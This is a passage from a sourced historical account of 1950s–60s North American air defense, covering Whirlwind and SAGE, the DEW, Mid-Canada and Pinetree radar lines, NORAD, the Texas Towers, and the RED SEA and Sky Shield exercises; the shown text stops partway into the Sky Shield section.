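When Valley went looking for a computer in 1950, most machines solved one problem at a time and then printed the answer. Air defense needed a real-time computer, one that takes in data continuously and produces each result before it is out of date. Lincoln Laboratory reports that the manufacturers Valley telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. Whirlwind was fast enough because it had begun as an aircraft simulator, though at the time its working memory held only five words, each a group of 16 binary digits that the computer handled at once. In September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field near Boston sent its data to Whirlwind by telephone line, and a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's screen.

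Whirlwind's weakness was its memory, which stored data as patches of electric charge inside tubes. The tubes were slow, and the memory failed on average every two hours. Forrester replaced them with small rings, called cores, that can be magnetized in either of two directions, one representing 0 and the other 1. The cores sit in a grid with a wire along each row and each column. Half the current needed to reverse a core has no lasting effect on it, so sending that much through one row wire and one column wire at the same time can reverse only the core where they cross. In a 64-by-64 grid, 128 wires can therefore select any one of 4,096 cores.

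William Papian, one of Forrester's students, built a two-by-two grid of magnetic cores in October 1950. The early metal cores took 30 millionths of a second or more to reverse. Cores made of ferrite, a ceramic, cut that to less than a millionth in May 1952, and on 8 August 1953 the laboratory wired the first bank of them into Whirlwind. The computer's operating speed doubled, and it could take in data four times as fast. Memory maintenance fell from four hours a day to two hours a week, and the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks. The gain in reliability mattered more than the gain in speed, because an air defense computer would have lost its aircraft tracks whenever its memory failed.

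### The Cape Cod System

Project Charles had advised building a small air defense system before a national one. Lincoln Laboratory set up the small system in eastern Massachusetts and had it fully working by September 1953, with Whirlwind as its computer. A long-range radar stood at South Truro, near the tip of Cape Cod, and smaller radars called gap-fillers covered low altitudes. In early tests, the gap-fillers had a much shorter range than expected, and the engineers had to improve them. The system could follow 48 aircraft and direct ten interceptions at once from two airbases.

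From October 1953 to June 1954, the laboratory flew test aircraft against the system two afternoons a week, and the crews successfully started tracks, followed them and identified the aircraft. In a later experiment, Whirlwind sent steering commands directly to the autopilot of a B-26 bomber acting as the interceptor. Its pilot soon saw the target ahead and let the autopilot finish the approach.

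Larger trials gave more mixed results. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, a total of 50 B-29s attacked Boston from different directions. The defenders sent 62 aircraft, of which 24 made successful interceptions. Even if each of the 24 intercepted a different bomber, more than half got through. SAC then provided faster B-47s, up to 32 at a time, which flew close together, crossed paths and split up to confuse the tracking. By 1957, after work on the tracking and interception programs, Lincoln Laboratory found that the system could achieve an interception rate of almost 100 percent, as long as it did not need to direct more interceptions at once than it could handle.

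That proviso matters because an attacker with enough bombers would try to exceed the limit. The tests also counted an interception when the fighter reached the bomber, and did not establish whether its weapons would have destroyed it. But the trials showed that a computer could combine data from many radars and guide fighters fast enough to be useful, which mattered most for the decision to build. By then the laboratory had 13 radars feeding Whirlwind.

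### The AN/FSQ-7 and its twin

IBM built the production computer, the AN/FSQ-7, which its engineers designed with Lincoln Laboratory. Forrester's team had also considered Remington Rand and Raytheon. The machine filled a whole floor of the direction center, weighed 250 tons and contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. It executed about 75,000 instructions a second. The arithmetic circuits could treat each 32-bit word as two 16-bit numbers, so one instruction could work on an aircraft's east-west and north-south coordinates together. This nearly doubled the speed of tracking calculations.

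The first machines had a core memory of 8,192 words (32 kilobytes). Everett and colleagues describe an air defense program of 75,000 instructions, each one word long, which made the program about nine times as large as the memory. The rest of the program was stored on twelve magnetic drums, which together held almost 150,000 words. A small control program stayed in core memory and fetched one block of instructions with its data, ran the block, wrote the new data back to the drums and fetched the next block. The computer kept calculating while a block was loading, pausing for only six millionths of a second as each word arrived. It ran every part of the program at least once a minute and many parts every few seconds.

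Memory also limited how many aircraft the computer could track. In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the machines then in production would fall short of their specification, and recommended increasing the core memory to about 65,000 words. McMullen writes in one place that the computer could not manage the 100 tracks in the specification, and in another that it could manage 100 but the specification called for 400. The second version fits better with an eightfold increase in memory. IBM was to fit the new memory from the fifteenth computer onward and add it to the earlier ones later.

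Each direction center had two computers because the Air Force wanted air defense around the clock, and a machine with tens of thousands of tubes breaks down often. One computer ran the sector while the other stood by or underwent maintenance. Several times a minute, the active machine copied changes in the air picture to the other through a shared drum, so the second could take over within seconds and the operators would hardly notice. Consoles and telephone circuits had no duplicates, since losing one did little harm. Lincoln Laboratory puts the time when both machines were down at 0.043 percent, or 3.77 hours a year. If their failures were independent, each machine alone would have been down about 2 percent of the time, or about a week a year. In 1954 Air Defense Command expected to pay $6.3 million for a single machine and $11.8 million for a pair with shared displays.

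Lincoln Laboratory had first suggested three computers for each sector, at separate sites, any of which could control the whole sector. Air Defense Command thought this would need too many people and telephone lines. It asked for all three in one building, where a commander could watch 800 tracks, but the laboratory replied that the switching equipment would delay the program by at least a year. They settled on two computers for each sector, on one floor of the same building. With three separate centers, the other two could have carried on after a bomb destroyed one, but the pair protected only against breakdowns because the building was too weak to survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

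### Half a million instructions

Writing the program took longer than building the computer. Lincoln Laboratory's programmers had written a working version for Whirlwind, and Benington, in *Production of Large Computer Programs*, recalls that it had 35,000 instructions and that twenty people understood it in detail. Nobody could understand the whole of its successor, the program for the AN/FSQ-7, which grew to more than 100,000 instructions. The programmers wrote about three times as many again to test the system, document it and help produce the program, for a total of close to half a million. Lincoln Laboratory gives the air defense program "in excess of 25,000 instructions" and over half a million lines of code. These figures can hardly describe the same thing, since programmers then wrote in machine language, where a line is roughly one instruction. The smaller figure probably refers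 to the early version on Whirlwind.

The world had only a handful of trained programmers, so RAND agreed in 1955 to recruit and train more. By that December its programming division had 500 people, and a year later it had 1,000 and was larger than the rest of RAND. The division became a separate company, the System Development Corporation, with a contract worth $20 million. Computer time was also short, because the programmers shared a single experimental machine with the engineers still developing it, the first Air Force crews in training, and visiting officials who wanted a demonstration.

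In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program, due that August, would not be ready until July 1957. That month, Benington told a conference of programmers that SAGE's instructions cost about $50 each, while others in the audience hoped to get below $1. He later called the jump from 35,000 instructions to more than 100,000 the project's biggest mistake. He thought the team should have moved the old program to the new computer almost unchanged and expanded it step by step, which he estimated would have halved the cost. He was judging in hindsight, but later work on the program gives his view some support. Once the first version worked, the programmers installed dozens of major changes at dozens of sites and were never more than a few weeks late.

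Half a million instructions at $50 each come to $25 million, about 1 percent of what the Air Force expected to spend on SAGE. Yet writing the program delayed the rest of the system. The Air Force moved into the first direction center, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, in May 1956 and received the computer in June, but the sector did not open until two years later.

### The schedule

Project Charles had predicted in August 1951 that an automated system covering one region could be in place by the end of 1956. McMullen's account allows a comparison of the plans that followed:

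| Date of plan | First sector opens | Last sector opens | Direction centers | Combat centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | January 1957 | January 1961 | 46 | No separate ones |
| March 1955 | March 1957 | November 1960 | 32 | 8 |
| December 1955 | July 1957 | March 1962 | 32 | 8 |
| December 1956 | July 1958 | March 1962 | 32 | 8 |
| January 1957 | July 1958 | September 1962 | 32 | 8 |
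| November 1957 | July 1958 | September 1963 | 29 | 7 |
| June 1958 | June 1958 | July 1963 | 29 | 7 |
| Actual result | 26 June 1958 | December 1961 | 21 | 3 |

The New York sector, controlled from McGuire, opened about eighteen months behind the January 1954 plan. That was four and a half years after the National Security Council's order to proceed and almost seven after Project Charles reported. The last direction center, at Sioux City, Iowa, opened in December 1961, eleven months after the original date for the whole system. By then the system had fewer than half the direction centers in the first plan. The Air Force also ran one center near Kansas City for training. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 direction centers and says IBM built 24 AN/FSQ-7s, so its count of centers probably includes machines used for training and programming.

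Air Defense Command could enlarge the sectors and drop some direction centers without giving up any territory, because engineers found that each computer could handle more radars than Lincoln Laboratory had estimated in 1953. The estimate had been that a computer with two heavy radars could also take 22 gap-fillers. Each further heavy radar displaced five gap-fillers, so six heavy radars left room for only two. The later fall from 29 centers to 21 came from cancellations as missiles replaced bombers as the main danger.

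The delays had several causes besides the program. Burroughs, which made the AN/FST-2, had planned on 800 vacuum tubes for the simplest model and ended up with 3,300. It delivered none of the four sets due in 1955. That year the Air Force also cut SAGE's funds for the next three fiscal years, limited IBM to one computer every two months and allowed ten months instead of eight to install and test each one. Together these changes moved the completion date back by sixteen months. The buildings went up roughly on time until July 1957, when the Defense Department stopped inviting bids for military construction while it reviewed the whole building program. The freeze lasted until November and affected three direction centers and 30 of the radar station annexes that were to house the AN/FST-2s.

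The schedule changes reflected a deeper disagreement. Some officers at Air Force headquarters wanted to see the first group of centers working at full capacity before paying for the others. They pointed out that the early computers were below specification and would need expensive upgrades. Air Defense Command wanted everything at once because it expected Soviet supersonic bombers, and Partridge insisted that even an inferior SAGE would be a vast improvement on the manual system. The Air Force asked the main contractors in 1956. IBM and Burroughs, which had an obvious interest in steady orders, favored the faster schedule, as did Lincoln Laboratory. RAND could accept either. Western Electric, which supervised the construction and had just missed its own targets, preferred the slower schedule.

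Partridge won the argument over the schedule in December 1956 and lost it again within five weeks. His case was strong for the first few sectors, where any delay left New York and Boston plotting aircraft by hand, but the slower schedule hardly affected those. It mainly delayed later sectors, which were to defend places such as Shreveport and San Antonio. From June 1958 to December 1961, sectors opened at an average rate of about one every two months. At that pace, the Air Force would have finished the 32 direction centers in the 1955 plan in late 1963. Building slowly saved it from buying centers that it soon no longer wanted.

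### The telephone bill

SAGE used about 25,000 telephone lines, according to IBM. In 1954 Air Defense Command's staff had worried that the circuits might not be ready in time, but their cost turned out to be a bigger problem than delays. In early 1956 the Air Force told Congress that communications for the finished system might cost $200 million a year or more. The House Appropriations Committee was astonished, and its investigators accused the Air Force of not trying hard enough to get lower rates.

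Major General Gordon Blake had to explain that federal law prevented the telephone companies from just giving the government a discount. Another agency was supposed to negotiate for the Air Force but was not equipped to do so. In Iowa and Texas, local communities set the rates. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company did obtain approval for a bulk rate, and by 1957 the estimate was down to $148 million a year. That was still more than half of Air Defense Command's $252 million budget for operations and maintenance in fiscal 1957.

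### What SAGE cost

Published totals for SAGE's cost differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest, $1.128 billion for 46 direction centers, is an Air Defense Command estimate from January 1954, before any had been built. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning* reports that in November 1958 the Air Force expected SAGE, as then under construction, to cost $2.195 billion through fiscal 1964. This figure comes from a comparison with a plan to put new control centers in stronger buildings, so it probably covers the centers, their computers and perhaps some years of operation, but not the radars, fighters and missiles. It was based on 29 direction centers and 7 combat centers, more than the Air Force finally built.

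IBM gives about $8 billion as the common estimate of SAGE's cost, and other accounts go as high as $12 billion. The only item IBM lists within its total is 56 computers at $30 million each, which comes to $1.68 billion, or about a fifth. Even that price is doubtful, since it is five times what Air Defense Command had expected in 1954 to pay per machine. Twenty years of telephone bills at $148 million a year would add about $3 billion. A total of $8 billion therefore seems possible only if it includes decades of operation or a large share of the radars and weapons, which makes it a reasonable figure for air defense broadly but a poor one for the computer network alone.

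Lincoln Laboratory states that SAGE exceeded the Manhattan Project in both money and people. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* makes the same claim in the same words, so the two count as one source. MITRE took over the engineering of SAGE from the laboratory in 1959, along with 485 of the laboratory's staff, after MIT refused to let the laboratory grow further. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or some $3.3 billion in 1958 prices. On the official figure of $2.195 billion, SAGE cost slightly more than the Manhattan Project before adjusting for inflation and a third less after. On the $8 billion figure, it cost more than twice as much with or without the adjustment.

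The claim about the number of people is harder to believe. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. IBM had more than 7,000 people on SAGE in 1958, Lincoln Laboratory had about 1,800 on all its projects, and the programming company began with about 1,000. Burroughs, Western Electric, the builders and the Air Force crews would add many thousands more, but neither Lincoln Laboratory nor MITRE gives a count near the wartime total.

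## The radar lines across Canada and the oceans, 1951 to 1961

A SAGE direction center could send fighters only against bombers that some radar had already detected. A radar beside New York would detect a high-flying jet bomber about 36 minutes before it arrived, which left little time for the fighters and less for dispersing SAC's aircraft. Between 1951 and 1961 the United States and Canada built three lines of stations across the continent and then extended the northernmost one over the oceans. A bomber flying due south to New York would have crossed them in this order:

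| Line | Approximate latitude | Distance to New York | Time left at 800 km/h | Time left at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | 69° N | 3,100 km | 3.9 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Mid-Canada Line | 55° N | 1,600 km | 2.0 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Pinetree Line | 50° N | 1,000 km | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours |

These times agree well with the three to six hours the Summer Study had promised. Cities farther north had less warning. Seattle, about 2,400 km from the 69th parallel, would have had about three hours against a bomber flying at 800 km/h. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the planners also wanted at least two hours' warning of a supersonic bomber. The DEW Line could give New York that much warning of any aircraft slower than about 1,550 km/h, roughly one and a half times the speed of sound at high altitude.

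### The Pinetree and Mid-Canada Lines

The Pinetree Line ran along both sides of the border and up the Atlantic coast to Baffin Island. Canada welcomed the stations but objected to the cost until the United States offered to pay two-thirds. Canada formally accepted in 1951. Ray's official history for the ADC Historical Division, *The DEW Line 1946-1964*, counts 33 stations in the Canadian program, 18 with American crews and 15 with Canadian crews. Nearly all the American-run stations were working by mid-1954. They had ordinary pulse radars, so their crews could measure an aircraft's position and guide fighters to it.

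Canada designed, paid for and ran the Mid-Canada Line alone. It used a cheaper method that researchers at McGill University in Montreal had developed. One station transmits continuously and another, up to 90 km away, receives. An aircraft flying between them scatters some of the signal toward the receiver, where it mixes with the direct signal and makes it flutter. The equipment needed little power and no resident crew, but it could show only that something had crossed the line, not the number, altitude or direction of the aircraft.

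Migrating geese set off false alarms on the Mid-Canada Line. The Canadians had tested the detection method in summer, when no large flocks were in the air, and discovered the problem only after building the line. The cost rose from an early Canadian air force estimate of C$85 million to about C$225 million. The line became fully operational on 1 January 1958, more than four months after the U.S. Air Force had taken over the DEW Line to the north.

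### Ten radar sets in five months

An ordinary air defense radar station needed several hundred people, including ten to fifteen operators watching scopes. Supplying that many people in the Arctic would have been ruinously expensive. The Summer Study's plan for ten-person stations depended on an automatic alarm that nobody had yet built. In December 1952 the Air Force ordered ten sets from Lincoln Laboratory for delivery by 30 April 1953, in time for that summer's ships to Alaska. Robert Naka, who designed the alarm, describes the work in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (2000), written with Ward.

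The engineers had no time to design a new radar, so they chose an existing set, the AN/TPS-1D. It came in crates small enough to carry, and its manufacturer, Raytheon, was nearby. They then had to make it steadier, because its cooling fan shook one of the oscillators too much and even people walking past could disturb it.

The alarm circuit accepted only echoes from certain distance bands, called range gates. The first version had six gates, each about 4.6 km deep. The antenna turned once every 30 seconds, about the time a bomber flying toward the station at 300 knots (560 km/h) took to cross one gate, so the beam would hit it at least once in every gate. Each time the beam swept across the bomber, the radar sent about 100 pulses in a quarter of a second, and the circuit combined their echoes. If the result was strong enough, the needle of an electric meter touched a second needle, which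 closed a switch and rang a bell.

The engineers had to decide how far apart to set the needles. If they were too close, random noise in the receiver would ring the bell, and if they were too far apart, the alarm would miss bombers. The antenna could point in about 100 distinct directions, so each station made

100 directions × 6 gates × 2 turns a minute × 1,440 minutes = 1,728,000 decisions a day

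Naka wanted no more than one false alarm a day, which meant an error rate of about six in ten million. At that setting, the radar had a 90 percent chance of detecting a B-29 on a single turn at about 130 km. If the chances on successive turns were independent, two turns would raise the chance of detection to 99 percent.

The gates suited the speed of a B-29, but a faster jet such as the B-47 could pass through one while the antenna was pointing elsewhere. A later version therefore put three gates side by side in each band. The production radar, the AN/FPS-19, also had a better antenna and could detect aircraft at ranges up to about 300 km and altitudes above 20,000 m.

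Lincoln Laboratory delivered the ten sets on time. Two went to a cornfield near Streator, Illinois, where crews trained on them. The crews connected the radars to the same power supply as the heating and ventilation compressors, which set off the alarms whenever they started, so the crews reported that the radars did not work. In the Arctic, clouds, ice and electronic interference also caused false alarms. After the RED SEA test of 1958, the operators went back to watching the scopes around the clock. The alarm had made the line look affordable and probably reduced the size of the crews, but it never fully replaced the operators watching the scopes.

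### The fence for low-flying bombers

The search radars stood about 185 km apart. Halfway between two of them, a bomber could escape detection by flying below about 600 m, or below 1,200 m where smooth ground reflected the beam. For an antenna 30 m high, the radar horizon formula puts only the lowest 290 m or so out of view at this midpoint, so the rest of the gap must have come mainly from the weakness of the beam near the ground.

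To fill the gap, Lincoln Laboratory adapted the Canadian method. It placed the transmitters and receivers of a second radar, the AN/FPS-23, at alternate stations about 80 km apart. According to Schaffel, the designers expected it to detect aircraft as low as 60 m over land and 15 m over water, and to ignore anything slower than about 200 km/h, which would have excluded geese.

It could tell a goose from a jet by the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the object reflecting it moves. For an aircraft flying straight toward the line between two stations, the receiver detects a flutter of

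frequency = (speed ÷ wavelength) × (y/r₁ + y/r₂)

where y is the aircraft's distance from the line and r₁ and r₂ are its distances from the two stations. Take a wavelength of 0.75 m and a jet at 800 km/h that is 8 km from the midpoint of the line. The flutter is about 116 cycles a second. A goose flying at 60 km/h in the same place produces about 9, and a filter can remove it.

The method fails for other flight paths. If the goose is beyond one end of the line and flies straight toward both stations, it produces 44 cycles a second, the same as the jet does 3 km from the line. The engineers therefore turned the antennas so they did not point directly at each other, which reduced the signals from birds on such paths. The small aircraft that supplied the stations flew fast enough to count as targets, and the engineers had no similar remedy for them. Naka and Ward blame birds and bush pilots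 for the many false alarms, and the Air Force abandoned the fence in 1963.

### Building across the Arctic

Canada accepted the line in principle in September 1954, and in November the two governments settled the route and agreed that the United States would pay. In December the Defense Department ordered the line from Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system. Diplomats exchanged the detailed conditions only on 5 May 1955, after the first parties had started work. Western Electric finalized its contract in July. The contract covered the company's costs plus a fixed fee, so it could start building before anyone knew what the work would cost.

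Western Electric had been preparing since late 1952. Its surveyors studied Canadian aerial photographs and flew low over the coast to choose sites. It also ran a trial line near Barter Island, Alaska. It wanted its survey crews to be unmarried war veterans under 35 who liked the outdoors, according to Farish and Lackenbauer's chapter in Bocking and Martin's *Ice Blink*.

A small party reached each site by ski-plane or snow tractor and cleared a strip long enough for a medium transport to bring in a light bulldozer. The party used the bulldozer to make a runway 1,800 m long, often on a frozen lake, so that large C-124 transports could land heavy machinery. Ships followed in the few weeks of open water. In 1955 they carried 127,000 tons, although the ice east of Point Barrow was the worst on record.

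The crews lived and worked in plywood modules that builders joined into long trains. The builders raised the trains on piles or gravel so that snow would blow underneath and the buildings' heat would not melt the frozen ground. A principal station had two trains of about 25 modules each, joined by a bridge.

Western Electric and the armed forces moved 459,900 tons of cargo, according to company figures reproduced in DEWLine Adventures' *DEWLine Construction Statistics*. Ships carried 61 percent, aircraft 31 percent, and barges and tractor trains the rest. Commercial airlines alone flew 45,000 trips in 32 months, or about 46 a day, although the Summer Study had expected to supply the DEW Line by ship. Aircraft accidents killed 25 people in 1955 and 1956.

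The Air Force formally took possession of the DEW Line on 13 August 1957. Waters, in *Space Heritage*, gives 31 July, when the line was ready for transfer but some tests remained. By either date, Western Electric had taken about 32 months from the order, and five years had passed since the Summer Study. President Truman had wanted the line complete by the end of 1955. Only two Arctic shipping seasons fell between the order and the end of construction, so a later decision could easily have delayed completion by another year.

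### Inuit communities

Neither Western Electric nor the two governments seriously consulted the people who lived along the route. Farish and Lackenbauer found that Indigenous northerners hardly appear in the company's preparatory studies, except as a small supply of workers used to the cold. A section of the site reports covered acquiring land as a technical matter.

The Inuvialuit, the Inuit of Canada's western Arctic, felt the change first because the trial line crossed into their territory in 1953. Many families eventually moved near the stations, where a father might find work. The historian David Neufeld, citing oral histories from the northern Yukon, writes that the lack of consultation affected people deeply, but that they also formed social and economic ties with the newcomers.

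In 1956 the Canadian government sent a young social scientist, J. D. Ferguson, to Cambridge Bay, on Victoria Island, to study the line's effects. He found that the contractors delivered water and mail, offered casual jobs and lent out machinery, and that the residents now looked to them for authority. The construction superintendent told Ferguson he did not want to get mixed up in local politics, though he plainly already was. Ferguson worried about the harm to community life but hoped the line would bring stability once people had adjusted. According to the chapter in Bocking and Martin, that hope was too optimistic. Some people received training, but few got lasting full-time work, and the builders left behind waste that Canada later spent hundreds of millions of dollars cleaning up.

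### How many stations, and at what price

The main DEW Line had 57 stations from Cape Lisburne in Alaska to Cape Dyer on Baffin Island:

| Type | Number | Equipment | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | Search radar, Doppler receiver, long-distance radio | Collecting reports and sending them south |
| Auxiliary | 23 | Search radar, Doppler receiver, short-distance radio | Reporting to a main station |
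| Intermediate | 28 | Doppler transmitter, mobile radio | Filling the low-altitude gap |

Other counts differ mostly because they refer to other dates or include the extensions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Burglar Alarm* (1956), a reporter who had toured the unfinished line under security restrictions could say only that it would have 50 to 60 stations, possibly more. Adding the later stations in the Aleutians and Greenland gives 67. Leaving out the intermediate stations, which closed in 1963, gives 29 on the main line. Sources also disagree about the crews. Naka and Ward call the intermediate stations unmanned, but ADC Historical Division says each had four or five people. It counts about 800 civilians and 36 officers on the whole line, or 15 people per station, which is 50 percent more than the Summer Study had planned.

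The cost figures vary for similar reasons. Western Electric's purchase orders totaled $347 million, including $198 million to Canadian suppliers. The magazine reported at least $400 million in 1956, and later writers often say about $500 million. The purchase orders probably exclude much of the military transport, which would explain a large part of the difference. The Summer Study's estimate of $370 million therefore looks fairly accurate, at least for construction. The simpler Mid-Canada Line ended up costing more than two and a half times its early estimate.

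### Getting the message south

A station that detected an aircraft still had to find out whether it was hostile. A few airliners already crossed the Arctic, and in 1957 Scandinavian Airlines opened a route between Europe and Japan by way of Alaska. Each pilot filed a flight plan before takeoff, and an identification center sent it to the DEW Line by teletype. If the aircraft appeared within an hour of its planned time and within 100 miles of its planned position, and the pilot made the required radio reports, the station classified it as friendly. Planners also proposed giving pilots sealed envelopes with instructions for a secret maneuver or code word, but the Joint Chiefs rejected this in May 1957 as too complicated and expensive.

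The station then had to send its report thousands of kilometres south. Disturbances in the Arctic atmosphere often cut off ordinary long-distance radio, so the engineers used scatter radio, which sends a powerful beam into the air and picks up the small part that comes down beyond the horizon. Neighboring stations scattered their signals off the lower atmosphere. The main stations scattered theirs off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer much higher up, and could reach up to 1,900 km.

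Wainstein and colleagues found that at first as much as 98 percent of the DEW Line's traffic reached the command post in Colorado Springs garbled. The connection between Barter Island and Anchorage was so bad that nobody sent operational messages over it in the last months of 1957. RAND had asked in 1952 for proof that an Arctic station could get a message through, and the trial line had seemed to provide it, but the trial had not tested the whole route. Sixteen companies handled messages between the Arctic and Colorado. They had no common manual, and the receiving end could not repeat a message back for checking.

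The Air Force made a telephone test center in Denver responsible for monitoring all the circuits, and by the end of 1958 most messages arrived clearly. For some months after the official opening, the line might therefore have detected an attack without giving anyone a usable warning. Its lead time includes those months as well as the construction schedule.

Even with good communications, the DEW Line could not follow a bomber once it had flown out of range. At 800 km/h the bomber would need almost two hours to reach the Mid-Canada Line, and it could change course on the way. The radars could also be jammed. Major General James Briggs, who had called the line unwarranted in 1952, defended it to reporters in 1956 by arguing that jamming would be a pretty good warning. Such a warning would be useful to SAC but less so to the fighter controllers.

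### Canadian sovereignty and NORAD

Canadians had reason to worry about American stations in a region where Canada had few people of its own. The United States had avoided explicitly recognizing Canada's claims in the far north, but Schaffel reports that Canada won this recognition in the DEW Line agreement, along with the use of Canadian labor and materials. Many Canadians thought that paying for the Mid-Canada Line released them from sharing the cost of the DEW Line.

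The agreement also let Canada take over any station on its soil on reasonable notice. After George Pearkes, the defense minister, toured the line in 1958, Canada began to use this right. At the four main stations in Canada, Americans held five of the six military posts in each data center. Air Defense Command saw no advantage in changing this, but the Air Force overruled it. From February 1959 each center had five Canadian officers and two Americans, with a Canadian in command.

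Some Canadians doubted that the warning would help them. In 1956 a member of the House of Commons pointed out that the lines existed to get SAC's bombers off the ground, which was little comfort because "we are going to be burnt to a crisp anyway". His concern was reasonable, since bombers heading for the northeastern United States would cross Canada, and fallout would reach Canadian cities. The case for cooperation was that the attack would come across Canada whether or not it took part, and that a working deterrent would protect both countries.

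The two air forces wanted one commander for the whole air battle. A joint military group recommended this in late 1956, and the American Joint Chiefs agreed in February 1957. John Diefenbaker, whose Conservatives won the Canadian election that June, approved the plan within weeks, apparently because he thought the previous government had already settled it. General Charles Foulkes later admitted that the Canadian military leaders had "stampeded" Diefenbaker. NORAD, the joint air defense command, opened in Colorado Springs on 12 September 1957 under General Partridge, with Air Marshal Roy Slemon of Canada as his deputy.

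Parliament then asked why nobody had consulted it. Diefenbaker tried to present NORAD as part of NATO, but the Joint Chiefs would not accept any link that might give Europeans a voice in SAC's affairs. The governments did not exchange formal notes until May 1958, when the command had been operating for eight months. Partridge eased the tension by making a Canadian his head of operations, and Slemon later said that the Americans gave Canadian views the same weight as their own.

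The arrangement did not settle what would happen if the governments disagreed in a crisis. In October 1962 the United States put its NORAD forces on high alert over the Soviet missiles in Cuba without first consulting Canada. Diefenbaker's government held its own forces at normal status until 25 October, three days later, a long delay in a system designed to gain four hours. In the northern region, where officers of both countries worked together, the Canadian director of a combat center technically remained at normal status for two days after the center had gone on alert.

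### The Aleutians, Greenland and the ocean barriers

The DEW Line originally ended at Baffin Island and the west coast of Alaska, so an attacker could fly around it. The Air Force added six stations in the Aleutian Islands and along the Alaska Peninsula, which became operational in April 1959. After an agreement with Denmark, it added four more across Greenland, which became operational in August 1961. Two of the Greenland stations stood on the ice cap. Their radar, the AN/FPS-30, was a newer Lincoln Laboratory design that could detect aircraft about 370 km away. Neither extension had the Doppler fence, because the planners thought the terrain made low-level flight unlikely.

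The Navy guarded the oceans with radar ships and WV-2 patrol aircraft, a military version of the Constellation airliner. It wanted the Atlantic barrier to run from Greenland through Iceland to Scotland. Air Defense Command preferred a line to the Azores, because it feared the Soviets would wear out the defenders of the northern route with feints and then slip a real raid through. The Joint Chiefs approved both routes in 1956. From July 1957 four ships and four aircraft at a time kept watch between Newfoundland and the Azores, and in August 1961 the Navy moved the barrier to the northern route. Full-time patrols of the Pacific barrier, between Midway Island and the Aleutians, began in July 1958.

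These patrols put radar where nobody could build a station, but the early airborne sets could not distinguish a moving aircraft from echoes off the sea. The Air Force flew similar aircraft closer to both coasts and had so much trouble with the electronics that by 1959 Air Defense Command wanted to give all its planes to the Navy. The Navy was reluctant for its own reasons. Bouchard, in *Guarding the Cold War Ramparts* (1999), judges that it excelled at continental air defense but found the work hard to reconcile with controlling the seas and projecting power abroad. In late 1960 the Navy asked to end the Pacific barrier to save money, and the Defense Department refused.

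By late 1961 the whole system stretched nearly 19,000 km, from Scotland to Midway. The 57 stations that most people call the DEW Line covered about a quarter of that distance.

### The Texas Towers

In the shallow sea off the northeastern coast, the Air Force tried a third way to extend its radar coverage, using fixed platforms. It planned five of these Texas Towers, named for their resemblance to oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, and built three. Each carried one search radar and two height-finding radars, according to FAS's *"Texas Tower" Radar*. A platform could hold larger radars than a ship or an aircraft, and because it stayed in one place, its crew could help guide fighters as well as give warning. The Air Force expected its offshore systems to provide at least 30 more minutes of warning.

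The first tower opened in December 1955, about 175 km east of Cape Cod. The Air Force had thought 22 men could run a tower, but by 1957 each usually needed 54, including cooks, plumbers and marine engineers. The turning antenna and the diesel generators made the whole structure vibrate, and the steel legs carried sounds up from the sea.

Tower 4, southeast of New York, stood in about 55 m of water, at least twice the depth at the other two. It rocked even in moderate seas, and repairs to its supports did not stop the damage below the surface. In September 1960 Hurricane Donna struck it with winds of 212 km/h and waves more than 15 m high. Schaffel writes that the crew had left two days earlier. Men who were aboard dispute this in a note added to Ray's *A History of Texas Towers in Air Defense 1952-1964* (1965). They recall that the wind was already too strong for the Coast Guard to evacuate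 them, and that the entire crew stayed aboard through the storm.

The Air Force planned to begin a complete renovation on 1 February 1961 and kept 14 airmen and 14 of the contractor's workers on the tower in the meantime. On 15 January a winter gale broke the three legs one after another, and the platform sank, killing all 28. More people died that night than in aircraft accidents during the construction of the entire DEW Line. The Air Force closed the last of the towers in March 1963.

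## Tests of the defenses against bombers, 1958 to 1963

No Soviet bomber ever attacked North America, so the best evidence of how the defenses would have performed comes from exercises. SAC supplied nearly all the attackers. Its crews crossed the DEW Line in 1958 and flew against the whole continental system from 1960 to 1962. The defenders were much better at giving warning than at stopping bombers.

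### The RED SEA test of the DEW Line

Between 1 May and 2 September 1958, twelve SAC aircraft, B-52s and KC-97 tankers, crossed the DEW Line 73 times at 2,000 to 45,000 feet (600 to 13,700 m). Wainstein and colleagues report that the search radars detected every flight. The stations reported 72 of the 73 flights, and the American and Canadian command posts received 71 of the reports. Some operators reported nothing, but other stations covered for them. The radio links, which had garbled most messages a few months earlier, had clearly improved.

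The automatic alarms did far worse. The alarms on the AN/FPS-19 search radars went off about 9,750 times in 125 days, and the evaluators judged only 14 percent genuine, which leaves about 8,400 false alarms. If all 29 search stations on the main line took part throughout, each had a little over two false alarms a day, when Naka had wanted no more than one. Operators could tolerate that rate, but the AN/FPS-23, the radar fence against low-flying bombers, sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

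Detecting all 73 flights is good evidence but leaves some room for doubt, because a line that missed one flight in 25 on average would still have had about a 5 percent chance of detecting them all. The lowest flights stayed at about the altitude below which a bomber could slip between two search radars. RED SEA therefore hardly tested the search radars at the low altitudes where they were weakest and the line depended on the fence.

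### The Sky Shield exercises

Even if radars detected a bomber over the Arctic, the defenses farther south might still fail to stop it. General Partridge planned a live test of the whole system, called Sky Hawk, for September 1959, but it was canceled days beforehand. During each of the three Sky Shield exercises that followed, the American and Canadian governments grounded civil aircraft so that the bombers taking part could jam radars without endangering airliners.

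Sky Shield I lasted six hours on the morning of 10 September 1960. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, 310 B-47s and B-52s acted as enemy bombers, some flying high and others low. About 360 fighters made 1,129 flights and tried to engage a bomber on 730 of them. Missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, most with the Army's Nike-Hercules.

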